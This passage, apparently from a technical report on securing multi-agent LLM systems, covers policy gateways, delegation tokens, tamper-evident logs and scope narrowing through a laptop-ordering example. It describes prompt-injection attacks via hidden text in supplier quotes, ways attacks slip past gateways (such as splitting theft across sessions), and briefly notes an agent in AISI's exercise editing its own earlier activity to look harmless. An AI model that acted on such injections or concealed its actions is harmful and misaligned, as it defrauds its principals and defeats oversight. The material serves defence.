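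As in Progent, a language model drafts the policy from the user's request. For the laptops, the policy could require the agent to read all three quotes and then place one order that matches the cheapest. This would stop the €19,900 order if the quotes have a price field that ordinary software can read.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien's policies by assuming that an attacker controls the agent completely, then checking whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks, the attacks mostly abused tools that the task needed. The policies ruled out 64.6% of these attacks, compared with 32.4% for the list of tools. Most of the remaining attacks put the harm in the content, such as a false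 statement in a report the user had asked the agent to write.

These figures aren't directly comparable to Progent's 1.0%, which looks better. Shi and colleagues measured how often a fixed set of attacks succeeded against a real model, whereas Tiffany and colleagues counted the attacks that a fully hijacked agent could carry out. The agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without it, but the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, largely because drafting the policy took time.

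The designs would handle the laptop agents quite differently:

| What the agents try to do | Rules on each call | Plan separated from data | Rules on sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order laptops for €20,100 | Refused | Refused if the firm adds a price rule | Refused |
| Email the customer list to a supplier | Refused, because no rule allows it | Impossible unless the plan already includes it | Refused |
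| Place the same order twice | Allowed, unless the rules change after the first order | Impossible if the plan has one order | Refused |
| Buy the €19,900 laptops | Allowed | Depends on how the plan compares prices | Refused if the policy compares prices |

A firm could both separate the plan from the quotes and put a price limit on the ordering tool.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

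Rules that check one call at a time can miss a leak of the customer database if the agent is allowed both to read the database and to send email. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defences that ship with agents are rules that check a single call or prompt. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on the combined effect of an agent's actions among the main gaps in current systems.

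Muruaga's answer is composition closure, a list of combinations that the gateway forbids within one session. Somebody first assigns every tool to an action type, such as "read customer data", "send outside email" or "place order". Let *X* be the set of forbidden pairs of types, and *H* the set of types that the agents have already used in the session. The gateway refuses a new action of type *t* if

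there is some *u* in *H* such that {*t*, *u*} is in *X*

Suppose a rule forbids both reading customer data and sending outside email in the same session. An agent reads the customer database at 9:00, so the session's history now includes that action. When the agent tries to email a supplier at 9:05, the gateway blocks the email. The gateway would also block it if one sub-agent read the database and another tried to send the email, because the history covers the whole session.

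The order of the two actions doesn't matter either. If an agent emails a supplier at 9:00 and requests access to the database at 9:05, the gateway blocks the request, even though the earlier email can't have contained any customer data. The rule is simple and safe, but it prevents some harmless work.

An attacker might get around the ban on certain pairs of actions by adding a step. For instance, an agent could read a confidential file, copy it into a shared document, and then send an internal message, without using any forbidden pair. Muruaga therefore also forbids some longer sequences, in which order does matter. The gateway refuses any action that would complete "read, write, send internally", even if the agent has taken other actions in between.

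The lists can be fairly short. For AgentDojo's office tasks, Muruaga sorted 32 tools into eight types and forbade seven of the 28 possible pairs, along with eight longer sequences.

### The soundness theorem

Muruaga proves that composition closure works if each outcome the firm wants to prevent requires at least one particular pair of action types, and the list *X* contains such a pair for every one of those outcomes. Under these conditions, no sequence of actions that the gateway admits can produce any of them.

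The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the gateway admitted every action in a sequence that leaked the customer database. The leak requires both reading customer data and sending an outside email, so both happened, one later than the other. When the gateway checked the later action, *H* already contained the type of the earlier one. Since the pair is in *X*, the gateway must have refused the later action, which contradicts the assumption. The proof for longer sequences is almost the same, but uses the action that would complete the sequence.

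The proof is short because most of the difficulty is in its assumptions. Someone has to think of every bad outcome and find a pair of actions that each one requires. The list also has to stay fixed during the session.

The gateway must also finish checking and recording one action before it checks the next, even when many agents are working at once. Otherwise, if one sub-agent asks to read the database at the same moment that another asks to send an email, the gateway could check both requests against the same empty history and admit both, even if a rule forbids the combination.

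Some legitimate tasks need a forbidden pair of actions. If a delivery is late, the manager may want an agent to look up 300 customers and email them. Muruaga's system lets the user declare this exception before the session starts, and the theorem then covers only the remaining pairs. During that session, composition closure wouldn't stop the agent from emailing all 300 names to a stranger. The firm would also need a rule on the recipients, of the kind Progent provides.

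### How well it worked in tests

Muruaga tested the whole gateway, including composition closure, on three public sets of attacks:

| Test | Kind of attack | Success rate without the gateway | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB | Disruptive attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| ASB | Stealthy attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 30.0% |
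| AgentDojo | Data theft | 75% to 100%, depending on the type of work | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

In the InjecAgent and ASB tests, Muruaga assumed that the agent would make the attacker's call and checked whether the gateway would block it, so the rates of 100% don't mean that real models always fall for these attacks. Some of the calls inserted in the AgentDojo tests failed even without the gateway, for example because the agent hadn't yet found the data that the attacker wanted.

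Composition closure did best against data theft, which normally takes two steps, getting the data and sending it out. Direct harm often takes only one step, such as a single unwanted payment, so there may be no pair of actions to forbid. The improvements against destruction and manipulation on AgentDojo came from a different check, which compares each action with the task the user declared at the start.

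The protection also depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, the success rate of data theft attacks rose from 0% to 39.9%, or about 217 of the 544 cases. Putting tools in the wrong category does similar damage. On ASB, a tool named DataExfiltrationTool got past the gateway because the test's labels classed it as writing data rather than sending it outside.

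Muruaga tested the protection with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of an AgentDojo task and an attack. It reduced the share of user tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused all of those actions. Completion fell most on banking tasks, by 18.8 points in the stricter setting. The smaller overall loss, about one task in 12, is probably acceptable for an agent that buys laptops, because the manager can place the order by hand, but it would be a serious problem for an agent that handles thousands of customer requests.

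These tests don't clearly show that rules on combinations protect better than good rules on single calls. In a comparison on AgentDojo with the same model, Muruaga's gateway and an earlier version of Progent with hand-written rules both stopped every attack. Task completion was 1.6 points higher on average with Progent. Many attacks on AgentDojo need a tool or a recipient unrelated to the user's task, so a rule on a single call can often block them. Rules on combinations should matter more when the task needs both actions, as with the late delivery, but the firm then has to make an exception. A harder test would use tasks in which the agent must both handle confidential data and contact outsiders.

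### What still gets through

On AgentDojo, 18 of the 609 inserted attacks succeeded despite the gateway. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was of a type the task also required. In 12 of those 14, the attacker wanted the agent to create a calendar event, and the task already allowed it to write that kind of data. The €19,900 laptop order would get past the gateway for the same reason.

Narrower action types would help a little, and rules on arguments would help more. Neither helps when the agent's reply itself does the harm, because there is no tool call for a gateway to check. Sankar and colleagues found that such attacks still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel conversations with their gateway in place.

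The other four successful attacks deleted files because nobody had forbidden the pair {read, delete}. To find such gaps, Muruaga suggests sorting the tools into types, listing the outcomes to prevent, and forbidding the shortest sequence of actions that leads to each. The firm can then calculate the share of listed outcomes that its rules cover. Muruaga's list for AgentDojo's office tasks scored 100% on this measure and still missed the deletions, because the measure leaves out any outcome that nobody thought to list.

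Composition closure also retains nothing after a session ends. Suppose an agent keeps notes between sessions. On Monday it reads the customer database and saves some of the names in its notes. On Tuesday the notes load automatically, and the agent emails the names to a supplier. The gateway detects no forbidden pair on either day. Muruaga designed attacks using full knowledge of how the system worked, and the only one that succeeded split a theft across two sessions.

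Muruaga leaves tracking across sessions to future work. A firm could clear the agent's notes every night, but the agent would then lose useful information. The firm could also make each session last a month, but *H* would keep growing, and an agent that had looked up one customer on the 1st couldn't email a supplier until the month ended.

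## Recording who acts for whom, and who answers for the result

A policy gateway has to look up which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. Anyone investigating a bad order months later needs the same two facts. Both facts depend on the credential the agent presents. If the ordering agent buys the laptops with the office manager's password, the purchasing system can't detect that an agent was involved.

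### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines two ways an agent can act for a person. Under impersonation, the agent receives the person's rights within set limits, and whoever receives its credential can't tell the agent from that person. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential shows that it is acting for the person.

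The purchasing system's log would look like this:

| Method | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Impersonation | 10:03, office manager, 20 laptops, €17,000 |
| Delegation | 10:03, ordering agent for office manager, 20 laptops, €17,000 |

The firm gets the same laptops at the same price either way, so nobody will care about the difference until something goes wrong. Then the impersonation entry is nearly useless, because the order could have come from the manager, the agent, or a thief with the manager's password. Security engineers want transactions to have non-repudiation, which means that the person who made one can't plausibly deny it later. With only the impersonation entry, the manager could deny an order they had placed, and would also struggle to show that they hadn't placed someone else's.

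An impersonating credential doesn't necessarily allow more damage than one that names the agent. The standard permits impersonating credentials that are limited in scope or time, or that work only once. A credential that impersonates the manager for a single order of at most €20,000 can do much less damage than one that correctly names the ordering agent but carries the manager's €50,000 limit. Identifying an agent and limiting it are separate tasks, and a firm that has done only one can easily believe it has done both.

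### Trading one token for another

OAuth is a widely used family of standards for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The program gets a token, a piece of data it shows to the service it wants to use. Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another at an authorization server, the system that issues tokens.

Suppose the orchestrator already has a token for the manager's task. The ordering agent could get its own like this:

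1. The orchestrator sends the ordering agent the task and its token.
2. The ordering agent presents two tokens to the firm's authorization server. The one from the orchestrator is the subject token, which identifies the person the request is for (the manager). The other is the actor token, which identifies the ordering agent. The agent also specifies where it wants to use the new token and what scope it wants.
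3. The server checks both tokens, and normally the requester's own credentials too. It decides whether this agent may act for the manager, and with what scope.
4. The server issues a new token for the purchasing system. In one of the standard's examples, the new token is valid for only a minute.
5. The ordering agent presents the new token with its order, and the purchasing system decides whether to accept it.

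In step 3, Jones and colleagues require the server to validate the tokens but do not specify the criteria. They also let each organisation decide whether to check the requester's own credentials, although they warn that without this check anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

The actor token is optional. If the agent sends only the subject token, delegation is impossible, and the new token lets the agent impersonate the manager. A developer who leaves out the actor token may not notice anything wrong, because the order still goes through.

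Three fields record who acts for whom. The "sub" field identifies the subject, here the manager. The "act" field identifies the actor, the party now using the authority. The "may_act" field identifies a party allowed to become the actor, so it belongs in the token the agent hands in. For example, the orchestrator's token could contain a "may_act" field with the ordering agent's name. If the reading agent then tried to trade that token for one of its own, the server could refuse.

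A simplified version of the ordering agent's new token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "login.firm.example",
  "aud": "purchasing.firm.example",
  "exp": "10:04",
  "scope": "order-laptops",
  "sub": "office-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

The top four lines give the issuer, the system that should accept the token, the expiry time (which a real token gives in seconds) and the scope. The rest is the delegation chain. The outer "act" field identifies the ordering agent, which is the current actor, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the orchestrator, which is the earlier actor. Both act for the manager, so the manager stays at the top level.

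The reading agent doesn't appear in this token because it passed no authority to the ordering agent. It only passed on a comparison of three quotes, and that comparison determined who got the order.

### Why a recorded chain limits nothing by itself

Under the standard, the purchasing system must base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors in the chain as information only. Suppose the firm discovers at 10:02 that an attacker controls the orchestrator, and the ordering agent presents its token at 10:03. The purchasing system isn't supposed to refuse the token because the orchestrator appears in the nested field, so the firm has to revoke the token or block the ordering agent.

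The standard also doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last, though Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse. If the orchestrator's token carried all of the manager's permissions and the ordering agent asked for the same ones, the server could grant them. The new token would record the chain accurately, but it would also let the ordering agent spend €50,000 and email the customer database to a stranger.

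Muruaga makes the same point about OAuth's delegation mechanisms generally. With these mechanisms, the server decides whether a program may act for a user when it issues a token. They don't calculate a smaller scope at each hand-over or account for what the agent has already done. Holders can narrow some other kinds of token before passing them on, but a nested list of names doesn't narrow a token.

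The full chain may not even be preserved. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating a chain across several exchanges. If the laptop order passes through two companies' authorization servers, one might keep the full chain and the other only the latest actor.

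Their draft proposes six ways to handle the chain, some of which disclose only part of it. A laptop supplier, for example, doesn't need to know the manager's name or how many agents the firm runs, so the firm could keep the full chain in its own log and show the supplier only the last link. An investigator who started from the supplier's records would then need the firm's cooperation.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that OAuth also has no consistent way to classify actors by type. A person reading the sample token can guess that "ordering-agent" is an AI agent. Software can't rely on that guess, so it may not be able to apply a rule such as "no AI agent may place an order above €20,000". Both documents are drafts, not finished standards.

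### What NIST and the OpenID Foundation recommend

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's concept paper on agent identity received over 600 formal responses. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* draws on those responses and describes people sharing their own passwords with agents as common, and as a bad idea in every context. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all bound to the identity of the person or system that operates it. This binding matters as much as the separate identity, because a log entry for "agent 7" helps very little if nobody knows who was running it.

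Even when an agent has its own credential, anyone who copies it can impersonate the agent. Many agents use API keys, long strings of characters that give access to a service and often never expire. A service can't tell from the key alone who is using it, and developers tend to leave keys in configuration files and logs. NIST therefore recommends short-lived tokens that work for one destination and a narrow task. It also points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove that it holds a secret cryptographic key, so that a thief can't use the token without that key.

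Scope is another weak point, because OAuth traditionally expresses it as a list of words. "Order-laptops" in the sample token contains no price limit, so the firm has to put the €20,000 limit in the purchasing system or the gateway. NIST mentions an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that allows more detailed permissions.

Recording who acts for whom is harder in two common situations. Many developers run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, so everything the agent does appears to be the developer's work. A shop that receives an order from a customer's personal agent didn't create the agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on replacing passwords, is looking at credentials that would link an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as still in its early phases. Until such credentials exist,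 customers will probably keep sharing passwords with their agents because that is easiest.

In August, NIST promised a follow-up on the principles behind durable designs, which Booth published in October.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, reached much the same view a year earlier. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the foundation, recommends replacing impersonation with "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which the agent proves what a user has delegated to it and remains distinguishable from that user. The paper is more specific than NIST about where existing standards are good enough. They work well inside one organisation while the user waits for the result, but may fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries, keep working after the user has left, or serve several people at once.

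It is harder to record who an agent is acting for when it serves several people. Suppose the office manager and an assistant, who may spend only €1,000, share a chat channel with the purchasing agent. The assistant asks the agent for 20 laptops and the manager replies, "Fine, and get some mice too." It isn't clear whether the manager has approved the laptops or just joined the conversation, and the sample token's top-level "sub" field can name only one person. South found no popular protocol that supports shared agents. A cautious firm could make the agent ask one person to confirm the whole order and put that person's name in the token.

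### Where the chain gets lost

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect models to tools. A study that Surapani and colleagues cite found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent that uses MCP calls an MCP server, which then calls the purchasing system.

MCP's original design had no authentication. Its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1, so the ordering agent can now present a token to the MCP server. But South reported that, as of October 2025, MCP had not fully standardised how the server then authenticates itself to the system behind it on the agent's behalf, and many developers had built their own solutions.

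The chain can easily be lost at this second step. If the MCP server logs in with its own account, the purchasing system will record every order as the MCP server's, whichever employee or agent placed it. If the server instead exchanges the agent's token for a new one, the new token can keep the chain and add the server as the latest actor. But the ordering agent then becomes an earlier actor, and RFC 8693 requires the purchasing system to ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to accept an order. The purchasing system could therefore no longer apply a €20,000 limit attached to the ordering agent's name. The firm would have to put the limit in the token's scope or enforce it before the call reaches the MCP server.

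MCP had also relied on a feature that lets any program register with a server and receive credentials. South warns that open public registration produces large numbers of anonymous clients. The log would then contain a valid identifier for each client, but no company or person linked to it.

Another MCP feature, elicitation, lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. An agent could use it to ask for the manager's password, which would let it impersonate the manager again. NIST notes that the protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

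The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) covers communication between agents, which may belong to different companies. Suppose the firm's ordering agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent and sends it the message, "I am ordering for the office manager, who has approved €17,000." Any agent could write that message. To verify the claim, the supplier would need a token from an issuer it trusts, in a format both companies understand. South lists delegation from agent to agent among the unsolved problems, because it creates complex chains without clear mechanisms for narrowing the scope. *AI-Auth* (2026), a July draft on applying existing identity standards to agents, proposes that systems preserve the user's context, use it when authorising requests, and record it in audit trails.

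These protocols change quickly, so a firm should test its own setup instead of relying on a description of the protocol. It could place a harmless order through every tool and agent in the process, then check which names appear in the final log. If the log names only a shared account, the record of who acted for whom was lost at some step.

Agents that operate a web browser bypass these protocols. If the ordering agent clicks through a supplier's website while the manager is logged in, the website has no agent token to inspect, and its log will probably show an ordinary purchase by the manager.

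### Logs that reveal tampering

An unbroken delegation chain may not show what caused an error. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the path of authority from the path of information. In the €19,900 order, authority passed correctly from the manager to the orchestrator to the ordering agent, but the error entered along the path of information, through the hidden line in the supplier's quote. A useful log therefore has to record what the agents read as well as who authorised them.

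Someone may also want to alter the log afterwards. In AISI's exercise, one agent edited its own earlier public activity to make it look harmless, and a person could do the same to hide a mistake. Muruaga's gateway makes this harder by linking the log entries. Each entry records the action, the principal, its scope, the version of the policy, the parameters and the decision, along with a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes completely if even one character of the data does. If *e*<sub>i</sub> is the content of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, then the entry's hash is

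*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*e*<sub>i</sub>, *h*<sub>i−1</sub>)

Suppose entry 42 records the €19,900 order, and somebody changes the amount to €17,000. The hash of entry 42 changes, so it no longer matches the copy in entry 43. Deleting entry 42 also causes a mismatch, because entry 43 would then follow entry 41 but still contain the hash of entry 42. A program that checks the log from beginning to end will find either problem.

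The gateway writes the log entry before it carries out the action, and refuses the action if it can't reach the log. Otherwise an attacker could disable the log and then place as many unrecorded orders as the agent's permissions allowed. The drawback is that a broken log stops every agent. Laptop orders can wait a few hours, but a firm whose agents restart failed servers would want a backup log. Because the entry is written before the action, it shows only that the gateway allowed the order, so the firm also needs a later entry with the purchasing system's reply.

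The newest entries have less protection. If somebody deletes entry 43 while it is the last one, the other 42 still form a valid chain, and the log contains no sign that a 43rd existed. Muruaga recommends publishing the latest hash at regular intervals and using storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

An outside copy is also needed because hash functions are public, so someone with full control of the log could change entry 42, then recalculate its hash and every later one. The forged chain would pass inspection, but its final hash wouldn't match the outside copy. If the firm sends out a copy every hour on the hour, an insider has until 11:00 to remove a 10:03 order undetected. Sending a copy every minute would leave much less time and add very little data, since each hash is tiny.

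These measures don't ensure that the entries are true. If the ordering agent used the office manager's password, the tamper-evident log will still falsely show that the manager bought the laptops.

### Many hands on one order

Suppose the log is complete and the €19,900 order has gone through. The firm has overpaid by €2,900 and wants to know who should answer for it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this kind of situation a "many-hands problem", a phrase scholars had already applied to public officials. Several parties shape what an agent does, and none of them has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) groups these parties into those who design agents and their components, deploy them, or use them.

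At least six parties could have prevented this order:

| Party | What it could have done | What it probably didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Sent an honest quote | Whether the trick would work |
| Model developer | Trained the model to be more suspicious of such claims | What the firm was buying, and from whom |
| Agent vendor | Built in a price comparison by ordinary software | How this supplier formats its quotes |
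| Maker of the file-reading tool | Removed or flagged invisible text | That an agent would spend money on the basis of the text |
| Firm | Tested the agent with a doctored quote | How the model and the tool handle hidden text |
| Office manager | Looked at the three totals | That anything was wrong |

The supplier is clearly the most to blame, since it planted the line on purpose. But the firm may not be able to recover the money from the supplier, and then the responsibility of the other five matters. Any of them could have stopped the order, so it may be fairer to ask who could have done so easily with the information they had. That points mainly to the vendor and the firm, because a program that compares three prices is easy to write, and both knew that the agent would be spending money.

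Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies that make tools for agents are often neither model providers nor system providers under the EU's AI Act, so the Act governs them very little. For high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts between the provider and its suppliers. The laptop agent isn't high-risk, so any obligations the toolmaker has probably come from its ordinary contracts and other law.

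Under the Act's July amendment, when a firm takes on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, the original provider must give it technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses. The firm could then have a provider's duties but little of the original provider's knowledge of the system. Similarly, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that companies using agents of any kind can't meet their duties if they have no technical means to monitor or override them.

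Kolt warns that if liability depends mainly on fault, designers and operators might excuse themselves by pointing to the agent's autonomy. The vendor and the firm could each argue that they never told the agent to choose the most expensive laptops. A good log weakens this excuse because it shows which permissions the firm granted and which checks were missing. If the log shows that the product placed orders without ever comparing prices, the vendor will find it harder to blame an unpredictable agent.

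### What a complete record settles

Two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct failures and assign responsibility for them. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that they want durable logs and a clear distinction between what a human intended and what an agent carried out. In the laptop case, the log would need to include the manager's original request. If it contained only the orchestrator's instruction to buy from the €19,900 supplier, the ordering agent would appear to have done what the manager wanted.

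With the original request in the log, a reviewer can see that the manager asked for the cheapest laptops and didn't choose the supplier. The order was within the €20,000 limit, so it didn't need further approval. The reading agent opened a quote with hidden text and then wrongly reported that this quote was the lowest.

The log doesn't quite prove that the hidden text caused the mistake, since models sometimes misread numbers even without hidden text. The firm could test this by running the reading agent 100 times with the hidden line and 100 times without it. If the agent chose the most expensive quote 60 times with the line and never without it, the line almost certainly caused the mistake. The test requires the original files and the same version of the model, so the firm should save the files and record the version.

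Other questions are legal, such as whether the firm has to honour the order, whether the vendor was careless to leave out a price check, and how to divide the €2,900 among several careless parties. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a technical report on agents that work across organisations, leaves it to legal scholars and regulators to work out how far existing doctrines cover agents and where new ones are needed. The AI Act gives individuals no right to sue, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, so anyone harmed has to rely on other laws.

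A firm can at least decide in advance who answers for an agent internally. Enterprise Security Tech quotes a commentator, Surace, who argues that every agent should have a human owner who approves what it can do, which systems it can access and what risks it may take. This is good advice only if the owner also has the power to change the agent's permissions or switch it off, because otherwise the owner would be blamed for actions they had no power to stop.

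People outside the firm need access to the record too. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's consequential actions to a human, check that they stayed within what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three. A supplier that lost the laptop order to a cheat has good reason to complain, but it can't see the firm's log, which holds the evidence. Agents that meet on the open internet pose a harder problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that nobody there has the authority to issue and revoke identities for all of them.

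Sometimes nobody can be held responsible even though the record is complete. Suppose none of the suppliers cheats, but the €17,000 supplier charges €100 per laptop for delivery and lists this on a separate price sheet, as it always has. The tool correctly extracts the total from the quote, the reading agent correctly reports the lowest total, and the ordering agent buys the laptops. The firm pays €19,000, which is €600 more than it would have paid the €18,400 supplier, whose price included delivery. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes harms like this, which result from many individually reasonable actions and leave no decisive contributor to claim against. The firm will probably have to accept the loss, but it can use the log to see where to add delivery costs to the next comparison.

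## Limiting authority at each hand-over, and taking it back

A complete log of the delegation chain helps a firm after a bad order, but it doesn't stop the ordering agent from receiving far more authority than it needs. The firm has to limit the authority passed on whenever one principal hands work to another, and it needs a way to take that authority back. In some cases it shouldn't allow the hand-over at all.

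### Whether to pass a task on

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes properties of a task that should affect whether and how an agent delegates it. The most useful ones for a firm are criticality (how bad failure would be), reversibility (how far the effects can be undone) and verifiability (how easy it is to check the result). An agent can safely delegate a mathematical proof to a stranger if a program can check the proof. An email to another company can't be taken back, so sending one calls for much tighter limits than drafting one.

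The laptop job does fairly well by these criteria. Reading three quotes changes nothing, and anyone can check the result by looking at three totals. Placing the order is also easy to check, but the firm can reverse it only while the supplier accepts cancellations.

A task can be more critical than it looks, though. Reading a quote is harmless in itself, but the purchase depends on what the reading agent reports, and a false report costs the firm €2,900. The firm should therefore rate a task by both its direct effects and how later steps use its result.

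Delegation has its own drawbacks. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can do a task itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, use an agent it has come to trust, or try a new one, and that these options differ in the resources they require and the level of confidence they provide. The orchestrator could easily read three quotes itself, but delegating the reading improves security because the agent that opens a supplier's text then has no power to order anything.

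In a long chain, instructions may also go unquestioned. People in human organisations carry out a certain range of instructions without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI models do the same with anything that doesn't trigger a hard safety limit, so that each agent in a chain acts as "an unthinking router". Suppose the manager asks for the cheapest laptops, the orchestrator shortens this to "order from this supplier", and the ordering agent places the order. The firm then buys the most expensive of the three without any agent in the chain asking why.

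One proposed remedy is to build agents that sometimes stop, question a request or ask a human. This would be useful, but a firm can't count on an agent to notice that something is wrong. The firm can, however, limit how much damage a bad request could do if the agent forwards it.

### A scope and the rule for narrowing it

In the design from *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga defines a scope as four sets:

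*S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*)

*R* contains the resources a principal may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle, and *X* the combinations of actions it may not perform in one session. Two scopes combine like this:

*S*<sub>1</sub> ⊓ *S*<sub>2</sub> = (*R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>, *D*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>2</sub>, *X*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *X*<sub>2</sub>)

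The new scope keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both old scopes (the intersection, ∩). It also keeps every prohibition that appears in either (the union, ∪), so combining scopes can never add a permission or remove a prohibition.

At each hand-over, software outside the agents combines the delegating principal's scope with a standard scope for the receiving agent's role, and the agents cannot influence the result.

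Suppose the firm's standard role for reading agents allows them to read supplier files and send outside email, because they sometimes need to ask a supplier for missing details. For the laptop task, the orchestrator's permitted actions are {read supplier files, place orders}. The reading agent therefore gets

{read supplier files, place orders} ∩ {read supplier files, send outside email} = {read supplier files}

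It can't send email, because the orchestrator had no permission to send email and so could not pass it on. It can't place orders, because its role doesn't include ordering. The same calculation for each principal gives these scopes:

| | Office manager | Orchestrator | Reading agent | Ordering agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | Supplier files, customer database, email, purchasing system | The three quotes, purchasing system | The three quotes | Purchasing system |
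| *A* | Read supplier files, read customer data, send outside email, place orders | Read supplier files, place orders | Read supplier files | Place orders |
| *D* | Supplier data, customer data | Supplier data | Supplier data | Supplier data |
| *X* | Reading customer data and sending outside email | The same | The same | The same |

The prohibition in the last row has no effect on the three agents, since none of them can take either action. It would matter in a task that needed both actions, because no sub-agent could drop the prohibition.

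None of the four sets is reserved for authority that an agent may pass on but not use. The orchestrator needs "place orders" in its scope only so that it can pass that authority to the ordering agent, but the scope would also let it place orders itself. The firm can withhold the ordering tool from the orchestrator, but an attacker who controlled the orchestrator could still create an ordering agent and tell it what to buy.

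### Limits on depth, spending and irreversible actions

A scope limits what an agent may do, but not how often or how much. Muruaga adds a budget with ceilings on six things: the number of hand-overs, the total blast radius, the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of actions from different domains, and the cost of computing. The firm sets the ceilings when the session starts, and each hand-over can lower them but not raise them.

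Ordering the laptops takes only two hand-overs, from the manager to the orchestrator and from the orchestrator to a sub-agent. A limit of two hand-overs prevents the ordering agent from passing its authority to a payment agent it chooses. A limit of one irreversible action would let the ordering agent place its order but take no other irreversible action.

None of the six ceilings covers the price of the laptops, because the cost ceiling applies only to what the firm pays to run the models. The firm has to add the €20,000 limit as a seventh ceiling or put it in a gateway rule on the order's total.

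A depth limit also does not restrict how many sub-agents an agent can create directly. An orchestrator that may not start a chain longer than two could still create a hundred.

### Why the blast radius can't grow along a chain

Muruaga gives every resource *r* a score between 0 and 1, blast(*r*), for the harm its misuse could cause. By default, 40% of the score depends on how many people and systems the resource affects, 40% on how hard the damage is to undo, and 20% on how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and outside email 0.78.

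Each principal *p* has a ceiling, *β*<sub>max</sub>, and a running total of what it has consumed, *β*<sub>used</sub>. Its blast radius is the set of resources within its scope whose score still fits in the allowance it has left:

*BR*(*p*) = the resources *r* in *R* with blast(*r*) ≤ *β*<sub>max</sub> − *β*<sub>used</sub>

The theorem is that an agent's blast radius always lies within that of the principal that delegated to it. The proof takes five steps:

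1. The narrowing rule intersects the sets of resources, so everything in the agent's scope is also in the delegator's scope.
2. The agent's ceiling is no higher than the delegator's.
3. The agent inherits the delegator's running total and can only add to it. With step 2, this means that the agent has no more allowance left than the delegator.
4. Take any resource in the agent's blast radius. By step 1 it is in the delegator's scope, and by step 3 its score fits in the delegator's remaining allowance. So it is in the delegator's blast radius too.
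5. The same argument applies at the next hand-over, and at every one after that.

Suppose the manager's ceiling is 1. By default, each hand-over multiplies the ceiling by 0.7, so the orchestrator gets 0.7 and the sub-agents get 0.49. None of them can reach customer records or outside email, even if somebody left both in scope by mistake. A sub-agent that uses a team document has 0.09 left, which isn't enough even for a calendar entry. The firm has to choose the scores carefully, because an ordering agent with a ceiling of 0.49 couldn't place an order if the purchasing system scored 0.5.

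Under the theorem, the blast radius can't grow, but it doesn't have to shrink. If a firm turned off the default reduction and gave every agent the manager's full scope, every step would still satisfy the theorem, but the last agent in the chain could leak the customer database.

Muruaga also ran the software through 99 invented chains of two to eight hand-overs. It gave the intended result each time, admitting 23 and refusing 76. This is good evidence that the software follows its design, but it doesn't show how firms will configure it.

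### Two agents with €20,000 each

The theorem compares an agent only with the principals above it, not with other agents beside it. Suppose the orchestrator gives the laptop purchase to an ordering agent, gets no reply for a few minutes, and creates a second ordering agent to finish the job. Each has a limit of €20,000 and has spent nothing. Neither limit exceeds the orchestrator's, so the theorem holds for both chains, but together the two agents can spend €40,000, and ten agents could spend €200,000.

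The firm needs one running total for the whole task, which the gateway can keep:

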